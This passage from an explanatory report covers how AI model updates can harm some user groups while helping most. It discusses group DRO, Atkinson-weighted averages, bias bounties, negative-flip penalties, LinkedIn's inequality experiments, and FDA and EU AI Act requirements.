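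*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of fairness methods on large image classifiers, using the celebrity portraits. The existing methods generally narrowed the gap between men and women in how often a model detected a feature that was really there, such as glasses. But they made the model less accurate for both groups, including the one it already served worse.

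The cause is the same as for group DRO without regularisation. A large model makes almost no mistakes on its training images, so it already satisfies the rule there, and enforcing the rule doesn't help the model satisfy it on new images. The gap can still shrink if the method makes the model worse in general, since a model that guesses at random treats both groups equally.

More varied data did help. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to blend existing portraits into new ones. With 10,000 original images, accuracy for the worse-served sex rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, and average accuracy rose from 89.4% to 89.6%. Although both rose only slightly, the gap in detection rates grew from 23.2 to 24.6 points, so a developer who judged the model by that gap would have rejected it. The trade-off came back when the researchers divided people by both sex and whether they had the feature, and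 blended more images for whichever group was doing worst. With the full training set, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

Group DRO neither rewards nor prevents levelling down. Suppose one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.1 for two groups, and another has losses of 0.5 and 0.4. A rule that favours equal losses would rank the second model higher, although it is worse for one group and no better for the other. Group DRO compares models only by their largest group loss, so it ranks the two equally. Ordinary training would favour the first.

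*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes setting a minimum for each group instead, for example that the system must catch at least 75% of cancers in every group. Making one group worse off never helps another reach its minimum. When updating a model, a developer could use the old model's result for each group as that group's minimum.

### Language models

In pre-training, developers use group DRO mainly to decide how much text to take from each source. The best-known example is DoReMi, a method from 2023. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that DoReMi minimises the largest excess loss, which is a model's loss on a source minus the loss of a reference model trained earlier. Subtracting the reference model's loss helps because some text is hard for any model to predict. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 on poetry and 2.0 on news, and the reference model's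 is 2.9 and 1.6. Plain group DRO would give more weight to poetry, where there is little left to gain. DoReMi would give more weight to news, because its excess loss is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for poetry. DoReMi learns the weights with one model and then uses them to select the training text for a larger one.

*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that random variation in the losses can make the weights swing back and forth, so a developer may have to process much of the text before the weights settle. *GRAPE* (2025) adjusts the mixture to favour the tasks that are improving most slowly. That could stop a gap from widening, but the slowest-improving task may not be the one with the worst results.

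A source of text or a task is not a group of users, so better results on the worst one don't show that any particular users gained. A developer could treat each language as a group, and excess loss would help there too, since some languages are harder to predict than others. But giving more weight to a language with very little text means training repeatedly on the same few documents, and the image experiments suggest that a model may then memorise them without getting better at the language. More direct evidence comes from preference training, where Ramesh and colleagues used group weights to improve accuracy for the worst-served of five countries.

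Researchers have also used group DRO in reinforcement learning for reasoning. In the usual method, a model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt receives the score

(its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. If one of four attempts is right, it scores 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so giving a group more weight can't directly help with problems the model never solves.

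Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, grouped mathematics problems by how often the model currently solved them and gave more weight to groups with persistently high losses. For three Qwen3 models, group DRO raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by a relative 9% to 13% over the usual method. This is probably because much of ordinary training goes to problems the model can already solve. These overall gains don't show how much the hardest problems improved. The groups also keep changing, because a problem moves to an easier group once the model starts to solve it.

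*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) reports results for the worst-served group, where each group is a task. The method shifts weight between tasks so that all of them improve, and samples problems so that training reflects those weights in practice. Performance on the worst task improved consistently, and average accuracy remained competitive. The method relies on answers that a program can check, so it may not carry over to advice or conversation. It is also designed to protect only tasks in the training mixture.

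## Should an update that helps most users and harms a few be released?

If a developer can tell which users an update would harm, it usually shouldn't release it to everyone, because it can keep those users on the old model and give the rest the new one. If it can't identify those users, the answer depends on how much a loss for a few people should count against a gain for many, and common decision rules differ on that.

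### Four rules and one example

Suppose a larger group makes up 90% of users and a smaller group 10%, and a developer has two possible updates.

| Model | Larger group | Smaller group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 60 | 78.0 |
| Update X | 86 | 50 | 82.4 |
| Update Y | 82 | 66 | 80.4 |

The simplest rule is to release the update with the highest average accuracy, which is X. If each of 1,000 users asks one question, X gives 44 more right answers than the old model, and Y gives 24 more. Someone who didn't know which group they would be in, and cared only about their chance of a right answer, would choose X.

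But the average treats every error as equally harmful. If an error harms people in the smaller group more than 2.25 times as much as it harms people in the larger group, Y does more good than X. If it harms them more than 5.4 times as much, X is worse than no update. Differences this large could easily arise if the larger group uses the model for entertainment and the smaller group uses it to understand letters from a hospital.

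Another rule is to rank models by the score of their worst-off group. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar principle for the basic institutions of a society. Y ranks first with 66, and X, with 50, ranks below the old model. This rule makes sense when people with very poor results can't use the product at all. But it doesn't count how much everyone else loses. An update that left both groups at 61 would rank above the old model, even though the larger group would lose 19 points and the smaller one would gain only one.

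A strict no-harm rule allows only Pareto improvements, which help at least one group and harm none, so it permits Y but not X. The rule protects people who have built their work around the old version and had no say in the change.

The main objection to requiring that no group get worse is that the rule can block very large gains. An update that raised the larger group's score from 80 to 99 and lowered the smaller group's from 60 to 59 would fail. Two updates can also fail separately even though together they help both groups. If one raises the larger group's score by six points and lowers the smaller group's by two, and the next does the same with the groups swapped, both end up four points higher. And if the old model served one group especially well, perhaps because that group supplied most of the training data, the rule could block any attempt to rebalance.

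If a developer blocks every update that lowers results for any group, checking more groups will tend to block more updates. In the translation test by Burkert and colleagues, this rule would have blocked all six of the OpenAI and Anthropic updates that raised the average score, although chance could explain most of the drops in individual languages.

A developer could instead set a tolerance, such as allowing no group to lose more than two points. But small losses can add up, and after ten updates a group could be 20 points worse off. The developer can prevent this by comparing each group's new score with its best earlier score, not just its last one. Either way, the developer needs every group's score under both versions. Responsible AI Tracker's *Basics of Disaggregated Analysis* describes a tool that shows these scores side by side.

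### An average that gives low scores more weight

The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a measure of income inequality that offers a compromise between the average and the worst-off rule. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, apply it to websites. Applied to groups, it replaces the ordinary average with

E = (sum over groups of share × score^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)),

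where ε is the decision-maker's aversion to inequality. E is the score that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual mix of scores. When ε is 0, E is the ordinary average, and as ε grows, E moves towards the lowest score. (The formula doesn't work when ε is exactly 1, and a geometric mean takes its place.) The Atkinson index of inequality is 1 − E / average.

For update X with ε at 2, E is 1 / (0.9/86 + 0.1/50) = 80.2.

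| Aversion to inequality (ε) | Old model | Update X | Update Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.0 | 82.4 | 80.4 |
| 2 | 77.4 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| 3 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 74.5 | 79.4 |

X is still slightly ahead when ε is 2, but Y overtakes it at about 2.1, and above about 4 even the old model beats X. This happens because a higher ε gives more weight to points gained by people with low scores. A point for someone at 50 counts about three times as much as a point for someone at 86 when ε is 2, and about five times as much when ε is 3.

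To choose ε, Saint-Jacques and colleagues ask people to imagine running a website that expects a million visits a week, 95% of them from one half of its users. They then ask for the lowest weekly total people would accept if the split were 70/30 instead. By their formula, a lowest total of 900,000 gives an ε of about 0.22, and 500,000 gives about 0.95. Even someone with the higher ε would choose X in the example above. A 95/5 split is far more unequal than scores of 86 and 50, so an ε that seems strict for website visits gives the lower-scoring group little protection when the scores are accuracies.

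The result also depends on how the scores are scaled. If they came from a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing alone would score 25%. After a correction for guessing, X scores 81.3 and 33.3, and Y scores 76 and 54.7. Y then beats X at an ε of 2, by 73.1 to 71.1.

Finally, the Atkinson average doesn't show who gained and who lost. If an update made two equally large groups swap scores, E would stay the same, even though one group would now get worse answers. A developer who wants to avoid harming existing users has to check each group's change as well.

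### Different models for different groups

A developer who can tell the two groups apart can give X to the larger group and Y to the smaller one, which produces scores of 86 and 66 and an average of 84. Even without Y, the developer could give X to the larger group and keep the old model for the smaller one. The average would then be 83.4, which is higher than if everyone got X, and neither group would score lower than before.

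This requires running and maintaining two models, and a way to identify each user's group. Language is easy to detect, but income or a health condition usually isn't, and many people wouldn't want a company to guess. Occasional mistakes would lower the scores only slightly. If the service sent one user in ten from each group to the wrong model, the scores would be about 85.4 and 59.

If the provider keeps the old version running, users could also choose between versions themselves, so the provider wouldn't need to classify them. This helps only people who notice that their results have got worse and know that another version exists. Often the company that builds a product picks the model, so its users can't choose. Offering a choice also wouldn't protect people who like answers that harm them.

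A developer can also update a model only where it needs fixing. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) used census data from Nebraska to train a model that predicts who has public health insurance. When they applied it to Louisiana, its accuracy fell by 13.7% on average. Their method, SHIFT, uses part of the data to find a group for which the model's performance fell by more than a set tolerance. It uses the rest to test whether the fall is real, then looks for variables that could explain it. In this case, those variables were demographic.

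The table compares retraining the model for everyone with updating it only for the group that SHIFT found. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random person who has public insurance above a random person who doesn't, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Everyone | Subgroup the original served badly | Subgroup hurt by general retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2% | 59.0% | not reported |
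| Retrained for everyone | 73.0% | 67.3% | 41.8% |
| Updated only where needed | 74.8% | 67.7% | 66.4% |

General retraining raised the overall score but left one subgroup with results that look worse than guessing. The targeted update did better in every column. However, the subgroup's results in the last column are weak evidence, because the 95% intervals overlap (24.6% to 59.2% for general retraining and 46.8% to 83.6% for the targeted update) and the researchers picked out this subgroup because its results had declined.

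Sometimes correcting the data can prevent the harm. Singh and colleagues also moved a model that predicts hospital readmissions from one hospital to another. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, differences in the patients' recorded features no longer caused a significant drop in performance for any subgroup.

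### Bias bounties

Software companies often pay outsiders who find security flaws. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a similar scheme for finding groups that a model serves badly. Each submission includes a rule that identifies a group and a model that does better on that group. Requiring a better model screens out groups on which no model could do better, such as blurred photographs.

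A program then tests the submission on data the developer has held back. It multiplies the group's share of the data by the reduction in the group's error, and accepts the submission if the result is large enough. From then on, the service uses the submitted model for members of that group and the existing model for everyone else. If the group makes up 5% of users and its error falls by 20 points, overall error falls by one point.

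Because groups overlap, one fix can undo another. For example, a new model for older people might do worse on older women than an earlier model for women did. After each update, the program therefore checks every registered group against all earlier versions of the system. If an earlier version was clearly better for a group, the program sends that group's members back to it. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

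a registered group's error ≤ its lowest error under any earlier version + m / the group's share,

where m is the smallest improvement in overall error that the program is sure to accept. This is close to a no-harm rule, and it also prevents small losses from adding up over many updates.

But the guarantee is weak for small groups. If m is one percentage point, the margin is 2 points for half the users, 10 points for a tenth of them and 100 points for a hundredth, which is no protection. The proof also requires about 1.3 billion held-out examples for that m, 1,000 submissions and a 5% chance of failure.

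The scheme worked with far less data in tests on US census records, where errors for registered groups didn't rise. However, the researchers measured those errors on the same data that the program used to accept or reject submissions, which partly guaranteed the result. The tests also showed that errors can rise for a group before anyone registers it. When the system that predicts income in Oregon gained new models for young and middle-aged people, its error rose significantly for a group that includes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

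Globus-Harris and colleagues also tried the idea with 83 students in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams cut overall error from 28.0% to 16.7% with 15 accepted submissions. Nearly all the gain came from the first two submissions, which were separate models for men and women. The last submission covered only 0.09% of the data. Teams that combined their own ideas with automated searches did better than teams that relied on automated searches alone.

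Using a different model for each sex would be unacceptable for some purposes and may be illegal in areas such as lending and hiring. The scheme also can't help a group that is missing from the held-out data, or one whose data lack the information needed for good predictions.

### Training an update to keep what worked

If a developer can't recognise the groups in use, one model has to serve everyone. It can still train that model to keep the old one's right answers. Yan and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

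total loss = ordinary loss + sum over examples of (weight × distance between the two models' outputs).

An example has a weight of 6 if the old model got it right and 1 otherwise, so training pushes the new model to imitate the old one more strongly where the old one was right. Some imitation of the old model on its mistakes also helped, because the new model has to be trained on the old model's whole pattern of behaviour to reproduce the good parts.

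When an image classifier was retrained with the same design, the penalty cut negative flips (right answers that become wrong) from 6.44% to 2.35% of photographs and barely changed the error rate, which rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. When the new model was larger and better than the old one, the penalty cut flips from 4.89% to 2.92% but raised the error rate more, from 25.85% to 26.53%, which gave up about 15% of the improvement over the old model. For every 10,000 photographs, the penalty on this larger model prevented 197 new mistakes but also prevented 265 corrections of old ones.

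Putting too much weight on the old model's right answers can make the new model worse. When Yan and colleagues raised that weight from 6 to 21, flips (cases the old model got right and the new one got wrong) rose to 6.94% and the error rate rose to 33.55%. Both were higher than with no penalty. The method also did little when the new model had to learn 500 extra classes, lowering flips only from 8.05% to about 7%.

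Averaging the outputs of many models can reduce flips without raising the error rate. With 16 models averaged before the update and 16 after, the flip rate was 1.70%, but running 16 models takes 16 times as much computation as running one. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new models into a single model reduced flips as much as averaging their outputs, and the single model takes no extra computation to run. Researchers have continued to look for better methods, as in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

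These methods protect individual answers and not groups. A group that the old model served badly had few right answers to protect, so it gets the least from the penalty. Bertran and colleagues instead train the new model to minimise

the largest of (a group's loss under the new model − its loss under the old model).

Group DRO, by contrast, focuses only on the group with the highest current loss, so it can greatly reduce performance for a group that was doing well. The table shows the change in accuracy for the worst-hit group, averaged over experiments that each added training data from a single group.

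| Test and old model | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Comparing each group with the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, ordinary old model | −4.7 points | −7.9 points | −1.5 points |
| Portraits, old model that protected the worst group | −48.3 points | −3.4 points | −1.7 points |
| Waterbirds, ordinary old model | −3.7 points | −5.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Waterbirds, old model that protected the worst group | −15.1 points | −2.7 points | −3.8 points |

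The comparison with the old model helped a lot on the portraits. It helped on Waterbirds only when the old model had protected its worst group, and even then group DRO did slightly better. Some group still lost accuracy in every row, so this kind of training can reduce harm but doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement. It also requires group labels during training, though not when the model is in use.

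### Trials that measure inequality

Test scores don't show how people respond to a change, so many companies give a new feature to some randomly chosen users and compare their average results with those of users who don't have it. In 2020, Saint-Jacques and colleagues described how LinkedIn also compared the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality, in the two sets of users. This can reveal that a feature has widened a gap between users even if nobody has labeled the groups involved.

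If a feature raises the index by 0.01, a person with the chosen ε would rather give up 1% of visits than release it. Each month, a team looked at the trials that had raised or lowered inequality the most and met the people responsible for them. If inequality had risen, the team usually recommended looking for the cause, for instance by comparing countries, or well-connected members with others. Many of the effects were unintended.

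LinkedIn once tried to promote a feature without hurting the rest of the site. A trial showed no harm on average, but inequality in how much people used the site rose, and the company eventually cancelled the change. In another case, LinkedIn began alerting job seekers within minutes of a suitable job being posted. Use of the site rose for everyone, but it rose more for people with weaker professional networks, who were less likely to hear about jobs from contacts.

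A trial that leaves out some users can give the wrong impression of how a feature affects inequality. Suppose a feature is available only to fairly active and very active users, and it makes the fairly active ones more active. Inequality falls within the trial, but the gap between the fairly active users and the inactive ones grows. LinkedIn therefore also estimated how each feature would affect inequality across the whole site.

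The index is less useful for detecting harm to a very small group. If everyone visits a site equally often and an update halves the visits of 1% of users, the index rises by less than 0.001 with ε at 0.5. It also measures use rather than benefit. Saint-Jacques and colleagues found that sending fewer notifications to the most active members reduced inequality, but this could be levelling down if those members wanted the notifications. An AI company that applied the method to time spent with a chatbot could count growing dependence among light users as progress.

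### What regulators ask

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI get some updates approved in advance by submitting a plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely impact. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again each time.

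The plan has to cover more than average performance. In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA asks for methods that keep the device safe and effective "across the intended use populations". It also expects the plan to explain how the maker will manage data, retrain the model and evaluate its performance. In separate draft guidance on the whole life of a device, the FDA recommends collecting evidence on whether the device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, including groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and age.

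Similar benefit across groups is a different standard from no harm to any group, but a maker could cover both by setting a limit for each group in its plan. For example, it could commit to stopping a release if the updated device misses more cancers in any group than the approved version did. The guidance consists of recommendations, so how strictly the agency applies them depends on its review of each plan.

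Regulators are still developing rules for newer kinds of AI. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards. It received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

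The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must document a system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant for. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects whether it meets the Act's requirements, or a change to its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

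Under these rules, a provider that released update X would have to record that accuracy for the smaller group had fallen from 60% to 50%. The Act sets no limit on such a fall, so the need for a new assessment would depend on whether the system still met the general requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for most uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 at the latest for AI in products such as medical devices. Most photo-tagging services and general chatbots fall outside the high-risk category, so their providers don't have to document accuracy by group under these rules.
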